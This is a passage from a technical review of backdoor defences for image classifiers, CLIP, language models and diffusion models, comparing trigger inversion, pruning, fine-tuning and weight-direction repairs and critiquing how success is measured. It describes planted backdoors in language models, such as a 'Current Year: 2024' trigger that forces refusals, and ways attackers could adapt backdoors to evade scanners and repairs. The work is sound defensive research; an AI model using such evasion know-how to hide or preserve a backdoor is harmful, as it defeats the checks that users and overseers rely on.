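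Abad and colleagues conclude that a backdoor is a region in the network's feature space that many inputs can reach, so blocking one route leaves others open. This fits the earlier finding that repaired models keep a trace of the backdoor. But the experiments don't establish how much of the remaining weakness comes from the backdoor. The searches had full access to the model and designed a separate change for each image, and small changes designed this way easily fool ordinary image classifiers too. In many cases, a standard attack that ignored d did about as well, succeeding on 98.18% of images against the BadNets model.

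Alignment with d is weaker evidence than it seems, because d points towards the target class, and any successful attack on that class would probably move the features that way. The natural control is a model trained the same way without the poisoned data. Abad and colleagues applied the original triggers to clean models and found no effect, but they do not report searching those models for alternative triggers. If the search succeeded nearly as often on clean models, most of the weakness would be one that clean models share, and a backdoor repair should not have to fix it.

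Alternative triggers are also less of a practical threat than the original backdoor. An attacker can use the same sticker on any stop sign, but must compute a new alternative trigger for each image. Abad and colleagues did not search for a single alternative that works on many images, and leave this to future research.

### Inversion for CLIP

CLIP makes inversion harder because it has no fixed list of classes to try. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore finds the backdoor's target first. It computes one noise pattern that makes the suspect model misclassify as many images as possible, then checks which answer becomes more common. In a model with "mushroom" as its target, that answer's share rose by about 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was two points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

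InverTune then searches for a mask and pattern that bring images close to the caption for the target. It penalises large masks, visible changes and large shifts in the image's embedding. It then finds the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger and retrains only those to respond to a triggered image as they do to its clean version. A second loss keeps the model's image–caption similarities close to their original values.

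InverTune needs this second loss to preserve accuracy. Without it, the ASR fell to 0.004%, InverTune's lowest, but accuracy fell to 0.12%, about the level of random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The abstract of *InverTune* reports an average ASR reduction of 97.87% and an accuracy loss of 3.07%, but both figures are in percentage points and match a single test, against the BadCLIP attack by Liang and colleagues. The table includes that test, the average over six attacks and the result for a larger model. It also gives results for *CLIP-Inspector*, which Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) developed for a different kind of backdoor.

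| Repair and test | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| InverTune, BadCLIP | 58.32% → 55.25% | 98.36% → 0.49% |
| InverTune, mean of six attacks | 57.55% → 54.96% | 90.22% → 0.34% |
| InverTune, BadCLIP, larger model (ViT-B/16) | 66.78% → 59.80% | 99.90% → 0.09% |
| CLIP-Inspector, mean of five attacks | 80.61% → 80.82% | 84.37% → 6.10% |
| CLIP-Inspector, adaptive attack | 81.62% → 81.04% | 64.35% → 4.23% |

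InverTune removes these backdoors far more thoroughly than CleanCLIP, which left an ASR of 75.17% in the BadCLIP test. But InverTune lowered the larger model's accuracy by seven points, more than other researchers' limits allow.

Reconstructing the trigger does seem to matter. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and retrained on the noise pattern from the first step, the average ASR was still 53.21%. The noise had identified the target label correctly but was a poor substitute for the trigger.

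CLIP-Inspector covers the case where an organisation pays a supplier to adapt CLIP to its own images. The supplier leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that generates a prompt for each image. A dishonest supplier can put a backdoor in that network. One of the attacks tested is called BadCLIP, but it is different from Liang and colleagues' attack of the same name.

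Here the trigger is faint and covers the whole picture, so a search for small patches looks in the wrong place. CLIP-Inspector drops the mask and limits how much any pixel may change. For each candidate class c, it searches for one change δ that solves

min_δ −(average over x of [l_c(x + δ) − max_{c′≠c} l_{c′}(x + δ)]), with no pixel changing by more than 4/255

where l_c is the model's score for class c. The search widens the gap between c and its closest rival. A class is suspicious if the resulting change works on most images and the search found it easily. All this takes 1,000 unlabelled images, which can be unrelated to the model's task.

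CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models, a set that included ten clean ones. Its three errors occurred on datasets where the model was poor at distinguishing the classes anyway. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse did no better than chance at telling backdoored models from clean ones.

Jindal and colleagues repaired each model by retraining it for a few steps on correctly labelled images containing the reconstructed trigger, which requires some labelled data. The ASR fell below 8% for every attack, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.58 points. They say accuracy stayed within one point of the original, although for one attack it rose by two.

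They also tested an attacker who expects the search and trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but ignore slightly altered copies. This lowered the backdoor's ASR from 98.48% to 64.35%, and CLIP-Inspector still detected it. They did not test triggers that are meaningful objects or scenes.

Both papers test the repaired models with the attacker's own trigger, and inversion works well for CLIP on that test. Abad and colleagues tested only ordinary image classifiers, so it is still unknown whether other inputs would activate the backdoors in the repaired CLIP models.

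### Searching for triggers in text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but there is no equivalent small change to a token. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a program can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following the gradient usually leads to numbers that don't correspond to any token.

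Trying every combination of tokens is practical only for the shortest triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years, and testing all five-token triggers would take about ten billion years.

The defender also has no list of target classes to check, because the attacker's output could be any text. Many harmless phrases behave like triggers. For example, adding "reply in German" to a prompt changes nearly every answer, as it should. The defender therefore needs a way to distinguish planted behaviour from normal instruction-following.

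BAIT, a scanner for language models, avoids part of the problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence has also learned to follow each word of it with the next. If the scanner starts the model's answer with the first token of that sentence, the model may complete the rest without the trigger, whatever the question. A normal model's continuation would depend on the question. The scanner can feasibly try each of the 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary as the first token.

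The defender learns from this that a backdoor probably exists and what it makes the model write, but not what triggers it. The defender therefore still has no triggered prompts for retraining. The approach also depends on the backdoor having a fixed output. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into whatever program the user requests has no single sentence to recover.

Sometimes the defender already knows the trigger, for example because a user noticed which phrase caused the strange answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* covers this easier case. The defender can skip the search and retrain on triggered prompts with normal answers. Retraining on guessed triggers is riskier because it can teach the model to recognise the real one more precisely, as in the sleeper-agent experiments. The attacker in the CLIP-Inspector test deliberately taught the model to do this.

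A defender may not need to find the trigger if unlearning one backdoor also removes another, as happened when Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor. This may happen because the two backdoors come to share internal features. If so, the many-to-one structure that Abad and colleagues describe could help the defender, because training against one trigger would change a region that other triggers also use. It would help less if a model had several backdoors that used separate features, which may be why Huang and colleagues had more trouble with multiple backdoors.

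## How the defences compare on large datasets and generative models

Most of the results so far come from small images and from researchers testing their own methods. Over 73% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed for *SoK* used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad's team therefore ran over 3,000 experiments, published in November 2025, to test whether defences that work on MNIST also work on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

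### The same defences on three datasets

The experiments covered 16 defences, four kinds of network, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Abad and colleagues also ran the defences on unpoisoned models. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) was the only one of the five main methods tested as a repair. Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, two trigger-inversion methods, were used only to detect backdoored models. They detected successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus, the clean-label attack that also survived several pruning rules.

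Four other defences help to put NAD's results in context. Metasift picks out a clean part of a poisoned dataset before training. PDB has the defender plant a protective backdoor during training. I-BAU retrains a finished model to resist harmful changes to its inputs, and BadExpert tries to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. These are the averages over attacks and networks at a 5% poisoning rate:

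| Defence | When it acts | CIFAR-100: accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | After training | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| I-BAU | After training | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| BadExpert | After training | 82.2% / 87.9% | 76.9% / 69.0% |
| PDB | During training | 62.2% / 22.0% | No result |
| Metasift | Before training | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |

NAD and PDB performed best overall on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, both kept accuracy between about 92% and 99% and had an attack success rate (ASR) of roughly 10% to 18%. On CIFAR-100, they reduced the ASR to 1% or less for simple patches and overlays, so harder triggers must account for most of the 20% average.

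Even there, NAD reduced accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-100 models with no backdoor, accuracy averaged 68.3% after NAD, while the four networks averaged about 80% without any defence. This loss of about 12 points far exceeds other researchers' limits.

On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The ASR averaged 50%, probably because about half of the ruined networks gave every picture the attacker's label. Models that had never had a backdoor also averaged 50% after NAD, so the figure does not mean that half the backdoor survived.

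Almost every other defence on ImageNet-1K also either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. PDB did not finish within the ten hours allowed. Only Metasift worked, keeping accuracy between about 66% and 80% on all four networks with an ASR of around 1% or less. But Metasift needs the training data, so it cannot help someone who has only the finished model. It was also one of the worst defences on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell to about 12%, so a defender choosing by CIFAR-100 results would have rejected it.

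The ImageNet-1K comparison covers fewer attacks than the others. It uses only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, because AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on that dataset even without a defence.

### Consistency and default settings

Abad and colleagues also scored how much each defence's ASR varies between datasets. For one experiment repeated on several datasets, the score is

(1/|D|) Σ_i |ASR_i − μ|

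where |D| is the number of datasets, ASR_i the result on dataset i and μ the mean. If a defence leaves ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 30%, the distances from it are 20, 10 and 30, and the score is 20. Averaging over all the experiments gives the defence's overall score, and a low one means consistent results.

Three defences, including I-BAU and PDB, scored close to zero. But I-BAU had ruined the ImageNet-1K models, and PDB had produced no results for them. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a defence that ruins every network can still appear consistent.

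Results also varied between runs on the same dataset. In ten repetitions of one BadNets test on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half. A defender repairing a single model could easily get a much worse result than the published average.

The main limitation of the comparison is that it used the default settings from each defence's published code. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but they accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. This seems especially likely for NAD, because its 2021 results on small classifiers came from settings tuned separately for each attack.

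Some evidence suggests that gentler settings avoid the collapse. In the BadBone test, NAD lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by only about seven points, but it left the backdoor intact. Neither test shows NAD removing a backdoor at this scale with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The tests also don't show how fine-tuning, fine-pruning or contrastive repair would perform on ImageNet-1K, and these methods may behave quite differently.

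### Models that describe pictures

A multimodal language model such as LLaVA can describe a picture or answer questions about it. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a small adapter converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. A backdoor could be in any of the three parts.

The two usual scores for captions are BLEU-4 and CIDEr. BLEU-4 measures how many of a caption's word sequences, up to four words long, also appear in captions that people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset, so "a red kite" counts for more than "there is a". Higher is better for both, but neither has a natural pass mark, so a model's scores are best compared with its own scores before the attack or repair.

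Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, planted backdoors that made models mention a banana, and counted an attack as successful if "banana" appeared anywhere in the caption. With a BadNets trigger on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, fine-pruning cut the ASR only from 98.2% to 71.3%. The CIDEr score rose from 1.1 to 29.4, about a third of the 86.6 that an undefended model scored on clean pictures.

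Those two scores come from triggered pictures, so they show how far fine-pruning restored the right captions but not how it affected captions for clean pictures. Fang and colleagues' own method left a lower ASR, 53.0%, and reduced CIDEr on clean pictures from 86.6 to 78.5. It changes how the model trains, so it cannot repair a model that has already been trained.

Other results from the same experiments show that a good caption score does not imply a low ASR. On COCO, another captioned dataset, a faint low-frequency trigger put "banana" into 98.9% of captions, yet the CIDEr score was 78.9, presumably because the model added the word to an otherwise accurate description. With the BadNets trigger, which replaced the whole description, CIDEr was 1.5.

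Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, tested NAD against a more flexible backdoor. They trained LLaVA-1.6 to ignore the main photograph and describe a small picture pasted into its corner. An attacker can then choose a new target after training by pasting in a different picture, or by computing a patch or faint noise that has the same effect. Trigger inversion therefore has no fixed target to search for, because the attacker may not have chosen one yet.

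NAD barely weakened this attack, reducing its success rate from 92.00% to 89.33%. It also lowered accuracy on GQA, a test of answering questions about pictures, from 60.45 to 57.17.

However, NAD had little chance of working, because the attack had changed only the language model. NAD's attention maps were designed for convolutional image networks, so Lin and colleagues could not apply them directly to the language model. They instead retrained the image encoder, which the attack had left frozen. The test shows that NAD does not transfer easily to such models, but it does not show how well a version designed for language models would work.

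The 92.00% ASR also overstates the backdoor's effect. Lin and colleagues use a separate model to turn the caption and the attacker's target into embeddings, and count a success if their cosine similarity reaches 0.6. This allows for different wordings of the same description, but a model without the backdoor may also mention a picture in the corner. LLaVA without the backdoor scored 43.33% with the plain pasted pictures. The 92.00% appears to come from the same kind of trigger, so even a perfect repair would leave an ASR of around 43%.

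### Models that draw pictures

Stable Diffusion makes a picture by gradually removing random noise, guided by a written prompt. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) edited the layers that connect the prompt to the picture to plant a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning rather than a specific word. For example, any sentence about a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard might produce a picture of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. All 100 new wordings they tested triggered the backdoor.

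They judged ordinary performance partly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, a program passes real and generated pictures through an image classifier, then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of their features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^{1/2})

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with averages of 1 and 4 and variances of 4 and 9, the distance is 3² + (4 + 9 − 2 × 6) = 10. Two collections with the same averages and covariances have a distance of zero.

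FID compares whole collections of pictures, so it can be low even if the pictures don't match their prompts. Chen and colleagues therefore also used CLIP to measure how well each picture matches its prompt. Pictures from an unaltered model scored 26.44 for ordinary prompts. The same model's pictures of the cat scored 9.63 when compared with the attacker's unrelated target.

They then pruned the backdoored model by increasing amounts:

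| Share pruned | ASR | FID (lower is better) | Match to prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.26 | 23.23 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.52 | 21.89 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.53 | 17.36 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.46 | 20.58 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.48 | 16.42 |

The backdoor stopped working only at 50% pruning, where the FID was twice as high as before pruning and the match to the prompt had fallen about halfway towards the score for an unrelated description. A model this much worse at following prompts will probably fail to follow the attacker's prompts too, so the ASR of zero may mostly reflect general damage.

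The pictures were better on both measures at 70% pruning than at 50%, and the ASR was still zero, so more pruning did not always make the results worse. Chen and colleagues pruned without the retraining that fine-pruning adds, which might have recovered much of the lost quality. Retraining would be worth testing before concluding that fine-pruning fails on such models.

In a separate test, fine-tuning on a public set of captioned Pokémon pictures left the attack success rate above 90%, whether it updated every weight or used low-rank adaptation. The clean data was rather narrow. Training on Pokémon pictures probably does little to change how the model draws a cat in a yard, so broader data might have lowered the rate more.

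### When the backdoor's phrase disappears but the answer is still useless

A language model can stop giving the attacker's answer but still give other bad ones. When ASR is measured by matching one exact sentence, these bad answers all count as successful repairs.

In 2026 a researcher measured how much difference this makes by repeating experiments from *Backdoor Attribution*, a study of how backdoors work inside language models. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmless requests with one fixed sentence when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Both methods tested first find the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal. Head ablation then switches those heads off. The other method combines their average outputs on triggered prompts into a single "steering vector" and subtracts it from the activations at one layer.

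Subtracting the vector removed about 95% of Llama's backdoor when only answers with the exact wording of the original refusal counted as successful attacks. But at layer 20, where the ASR was lowest, 69.5% of the answers were still a refusal, "Sorry. I can not help with that." These weren't counted because the original refusal began "I am sorry".

The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. In a check of 280 answers, its judgements were right 95.4% of the time, about as often as the researcher's own. The new success rate compares the share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair, G_after, with the share expected from the same model without the trigger, G_normal:

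behavioural ASR = 1 − G_after / G_normal

For Llama, the shares were 30.47% and 65.63%, giving a behavioural ASR of 53.6%. By this measure, the removal rate was 46% rather than the apparent 95%. For Qwen, it was 28% rather than 75%. Dividing by G_normal matters because these models often gave poor answers even without a trigger, and a repair should not have to improve on that baseline.

The 46% figure favours the method because it comes from layer 11, where the model gave the most good answers. A defender relying on the exact-sentence ASR would have chosen layer 20, where the model gave only about a tenth as many good answers and the removal would have been roughly 5%.

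Head ablation did even worse on Llama. Switching off 32 heads removed about 1% of the backdoor. It appeared to remove about 30% because refusals in different words were counted as successes. Ablation also made both models give more wrong answers and refusals to ordinary prompts. This damage began by the time enough heads were switched off to weaken the backdoor, and sometimes earlier.

Neither method is one of the five main repairs, so these percentages do not apply to fine-tuning or trigger inversion. But the problem with the measure can affect any of the five when the attacker's output is free text. Triggered accuracy, the measure used for trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning, avoids this problem only when each text has a single correct label. Someone has to judge the quality of open-ended answers.

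### Newer repairs that report low costs

Several recent methods have reportedly achieved much better results on generative models. Lethe (2025) trains a clean model on a small dataset and merges it with the backdoored one to dilute the backdoor. It also adds relevant, harmless text to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, but this helps only while the text keeps being added. In tests on five language models and eight attacks, Lethe outperformed eight other defences. It reduced the ASR by 98% at best while largely preserving ordinary performance, and it also held up against attacks designed to get around it.

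Locphylax (2025) does not require the defender to know the trigger. It plants known backdoors in the suspect model, and these tend to gather with the unknown backdoor in the same part of the model's internal representations. Further fine-tuning on normal answers then disrupts them together. The average ASR after repair was 4.41%, and ordinary performance stayed within 0.5% of the original.

Huang and colleagues did something similar with AI agents, which is separate evidence that the idea works, though their method reduced ordinary performance more. An attacker who expected this defence might try to keep the original backdoor's representation separate from that of any backdoor the defender could plant.

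Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, take a different approach for models that read pictures. Their method, OrthoPurify, starts from the public weights that the attacker fine-tuned. Subtracting the public weights W_pre from the suspect weights W_bd leaves the update:

ΔW = W_bd − W_pre

Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how much they contribute. When Yang and colleagues compared backdoored updates with clean ones for the same task, most of the leading directions lay within 30 degrees of their counterparts, but one direction in the backdoored update was always more than 70 degrees from its nearest counterpart. The total size of the update was almost the same, so the backdoor seemed to have replaced a direction that would otherwise have contributed to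 the task.

A defender does not have the clean update, but can approximate it:

1. Fine-tune the public weights on a few clean examples, usually for 2 to 16 steps.
2. Find the leading directions of this small update and of the suspect update.
3. Measure the angles between the two sets, and mark any direction in the suspect update that is more than 50 degrees away.
4. Remove the marked directions from the suspect update.

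If the columns of D hold the marked directions, the last step is

W_pur = W_bd − ΔW D Dᵀ

Suppose a clean update uses the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the suspect update uses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). They share the first direction, but the suspect update's second direction is perpendicular to both clean directions. Removing that second direction changes a row of the suspect update from (0.3, 0, 0.5) to (0.3, 0, 0). This keeps the rest of what the model learned and involves no further training.

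A few steps are enough because an update is a sum of gradients. If the clean examples come from the same task, their gradients point in similar directions from the start, and longer training mostly makes the sum larger. The hijacked directions found after two steps with eight examples each had a cosine similarity of over 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model.

Yang and colleagues report that OrthoPurify brought the ASR close to zero for six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, and preserved or improved ordinary performance. They compared it with clean fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and pruning by channel Lipschitzness. Those four methods each left at least 93% of the update's strength along the hijacked directions, whereas OrthoPurify left at most 17%.

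That last comparison favours OrthoPurify because it measures how much remains of what the method removes. Another repair could break the backdoor elsewhere in the model. When Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the update, the backdoor mostly stopped working, so it also depends on directions that OrthoPurify leaves in place. The stronger evidence for OrthoPurify is that removing the hijacked directions brought the ASR to zero. The researchers also adapted the baselines from methods for image classifiers, so they are not the strongest available for these models.

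OrthoPurify's advantage comes largely from having the public weights. Someone who downloads a complete model of unknown origin has no such weights to subtract. If the public weights already contained a backdoor, the update would contain no trace of it. The main tests also cover only attacks that change just the adapter, although Yang and colleagues report that the method extends to backdoors in the image encoder or the whole model.

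The attacker in this setting controls the whole fine-tuning process, so they could adapt the attack to evade the defence. They could penalise any leading direction that differs too much from those of a clean update, or store the backdoor in weaker directions that the method does not compare. Grond used a similar strategy successfully against pruning.

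## Why removal costs clean performance

Comparing one model's accuracy before and after a repair cannot isolate the effect of removing the backdoor. If accuracy falls from 92% to 91%, the same repair might have lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor just as much. A repair might even improve a model whose training was stopped too early.

### The never-poisoned twin

Xu and colleagues, who proposed the utility floor, added a control. For each backdoored network, they trained a twin with the same recipe and random seed, but with the original images in place of the poisoned ones. They then applied the same defence to the twin. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container, which is subtracted when weighing its contents.

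BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained on 50,000 images, ten of them poisoned. Xu and colleagues used a twin only if the trigger worked on less than 5% of images. Twins trained with no poisoned images gave tares within 0.35 points of those from twins trained with ten.

If Q is clean accuracy and D(θ) is model θ after the defence, then

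Q(θ_pois) − Q(D(θ_pois)) = [Q(θ_twin) − Q(D(θ_twin))] + extra loss

The left side is the cost that papers usually report, and the bracket is the twin's loss. The extra loss is defined as the remainder, so the equation always holds. If a paper measures the drop from a model other than the poisoned one, the equation needs another term for the difference between the two models.

For fine-tuning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the averages over 11 pairs of networks were:

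| | Before | After | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |

The reported cost of 1.01 points is therefore 0.13 + 0.88. The same calculation for seven defences gives:

| Defence | Reported cost | Twin's loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
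| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

All seven lowered the twin's accuracy, although fine-tuning's true effect could be zero. SAU and I-BAU, both unlearning defences, lowered the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's, probably because the twins started about two points higher and their accuracy could fall further.

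An eighth defence, ABL, lowered the twins' performance by 33.2 points on average. ABL retrains the network, picks out the examples with the lowest loss, which are usually the poisoned ones, and makes the network unlearn them. The twins had almost no poisoned examples, so ABL made them unlearn ordinary images.

A defender who does not know whether a model has a backdoor should care about both the reported cost and the twin's loss. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost is

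(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported cost

Fine-pruning has a smaller reported performance loss than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning does less harm to a clean model. Using the figures above, the two methods lose equal performance at p ≈ 0.43, and fine-tuning loses less below that. Xu and colleagues found this kind of reversal only for BadNets. No reversals were statistically significant for WaNet or Blended.

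### Repairs that seem to improve the model

For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the reported cost also depends on an odd training setting. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training lets the weights settle and usually raises accuracy. BackdoorBench lowers it gradually over 100 epochs for most attacks, but for these three it schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, when training is already over. The original code for these attacks has the same schedule but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

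The resulting networks are unusually inaccurate, and fine-tuning them continues their unfinished training. To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table gives the average change in the twins' accuracy after fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD:

| Attack | Learning rate never lowered | Learning rate lowered gradually |
|---|---|---|
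| WaNet | +1.84 points | −0.78 points |
| BadNets | +2.08 points | −0.50 points |

These twins had no backdoor to remove, so the gains came entirely from their poor starting point. The learning-rate schedule also affected removal. On backdoored BadNets models, the three repairs succeeded in all 33 attempts when training had lowered the learning rate, but in only 15 of 33 when it had not.

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) does not reflect these gains, because it counts any rise in accuracy as no change. In the benchmark's public CIFAR-10 results, accuracy rose in 13 of the 15 cases that Xu and colleagues checked for the three undertrained attacks, but in none of 25 cases for properly trained models.

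Undertraining hardly affects a ranking of defences against one attack, since they all start from the same model. It matters more when someone averages over attacks or concludes that a repair improves accuracy. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied on undertrained models to claim that their defence did not reduce clean performance. One of these, on a method called CGD, reported a 3.4% improvement for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on an unpoisoned model trained the same way, accuracy rose by 2.43 points. After they corrected the training schedule, accuracy fell by 0.41 points instead.

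### How much of the cost is due to removal

The extra loss in the equation may not all come from removing the backdoor. With Neural Cleanse, most of it seems to come from the retraining itself. This defence retrains a model only if it detects a trigger, so it usually leaves a clean twin unchanged. In one set of tests, the backdoored models lost 5.01 points of accuracy and their twins lost none, so subtraction would count all 5.01 points as the effect of removal. But when Xu and colleagues forced the same retraining on a never-poisoned model, its accuracy fell by 3.40 points.

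The different starting points cause another difficulty. To isolate the cost of removal, one would need a model with no backdoor that starts at the same accuracy as the backdoored one. Xu and colleagues made such models in two ways, and got conflicting answers:

- They gave 3% of the training images random wrong labels, which lowered accuracy by 1.21 points. The defences repaired much of this damage, so the extra loss was −0.65 points.
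- They trained on only 75% of the data, which lowered accuracy by 1.12 points. The defences did not repair this, and the extra loss was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Neither model had a backdoor, so removal cannot explain either figure. In the BackdoorBench tests, the backdoored models started 2.06 points below their twins. If the trend from the mislabelled data holds at that gap, removal accounts for 64% of the average reported drop in clean performance. With the trend from the missing data, it accounts for about −3%, effectively none. Without any adjustment, the share is 15%. The defences did not close the gap for poisoned data or for missing data, but Xu and colleagues do not consider this similarity conclusive. Their study therefore does not establish how much of the drop is due to removal.

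### The clean-data budget

The amount of clean data can change the reported drop in performance as much as the choice of method does. Xu and colleagues applied fine-pruning and fine-tuning to CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor, varying only the amount of clean data. They also ran each repair on matching backdoored models to see how often it removed the backdoor.

| Share of training data | Fine-pruning: loss without a backdoor | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: loss without a backdoor | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
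|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 points | 9 of 9 | 0.97 points | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 points | 9 of 9 | 1.06 points | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 points | 10 of 10 | 0.72 points | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 points | 9 of 9 | −0.08 points | 10 of 10 |

The loss of clean performance from fine-pruning falls steadily as the amount of data grows. The papers that introduced fine-pruning, NAD, adversarial neuron pruning and Neural Cleanse reported main losses between 0.2 and 3.6 points. Differences in the amount of data alone could produce nearly that whole range on models without a backdoor, so losses from papers that used different amounts are not comparable.

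Fine-tuning follows a different pattern because the number of epochs stayed the same as the amount of data changed. With 1% of the data, ten epochs contain very few steps, so the model hardly changes and keeps both its accuracy and its backdoor. Adding data increases the number of steps, which at first lowers clean accuracy more. Only larger datasets represent the original training data well enough to prevent this loss.

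Both methods removed every backdoor with almost no loss in clean performance when they had all the clean data. But a defender with that much clean data could also train a new model from scratch.

The pattern did not hold for a language model. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on 250 to 4,000 examples lowered the twin's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 7.5 to 14.4 points, with no clear trend. This is weak evidence about the effect of the budget, because Xu and colleagues tested only one pair of models and some training runs were unstable.

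### Why every method loses accuracy

All five repairs have to preserve a model's abilities using far less data than the model was trained on. Many settings of the weights fit a small clean set equally well but produce different outputs on other images, so a repair can damage abilities that the clean set does not test.

Xu and colleagues pruned 60% of a clean ResNet-18, then retrained it. Accuracy ended 27.83 points lower when they used 1% of the data and 1.10 points lower when they used all of it. The shortage of examples for retraining the remaining neurons therefore reduced accuracy much more than the loss of the pruned ones.

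The defender also does not know what to remove. Clean images may give the backdoor's neurons almost no gradient, so a defender without the trigger has to change the model broadly enough to disrupt those neurons by accident. Better information can make removal much less damaging to clean performance. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used the original weights of a Qwen model, saved before the poisoning. Moving the poisoned weights 5% of the way back towards the originals cut the attack success rate from 98% to 10%, and the MMLU score rose slightly, from 71.9 to 72.4.

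Fine-tuning without that information lowered clean performance by several points for a similar reduction in ASR. The remaining 10% ASR is above the 5% threshold that Xu and colleagues use for success, and only someone who kept the earlier weights could use this method. Still, the result shows that undoing a known change can reduce clean performance far less than searching for an unknown one.

Even for a defender with perfect information, removing a backdoor lowers the model's accuracy if the backdoor and the model's normal abilities use the same features. In earlier pruning experiments, some neurons served both. The same can happen with directions in a layer's activations. If a repair removes everything along the backdoor's direction, a useful direction at right angles to it stays intact. A useful direction at 60 degrees to it loses 13% of its length, and one at 30 degrees loses half.

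Eggen and colleagues built an attack around this kind of overlap. They took a trained network and found the direction ν in a late layer that best separates two classes, such as ships and trucks. They then adjusted that layer's weights, aiming to change their covariance from roughly σ²I to

Σ = σ²I + θνν^T

This raises the variance of the weights along ν from σ² to σ² + θ and leaves it unchanged in other directions. They then computed a trigger that pushes pictures of ships along ν until the network classifies them as trucks. The network also needs ν to tell ships from trucks, so a defender cannot simply delete it.

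The same trigger often fools the clean network too, because that network also uses ν. A perfect repair would therefore bring the attack success rate (ASR) down only to its level on the clean network. The table compares that level with the ASR on the attacked ResNet-18 before and after two defences. Clipping limits the size of the largest weights. Both defences could lower accuracy by up to 5%.

| Source → target | Clean model | Attacked model | After pruning | After clipping |
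|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Deer → horse | 64% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| One blood cell type → another | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% |
| One tissue type → another | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% |

The defences had almost no effect in the first two cases, but clipping brought the attack success rate to within five points of the clean model's in the third case and eight points in the fourth. These last two results are hard to reconcile with Eggen and colleagues' conclusion that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

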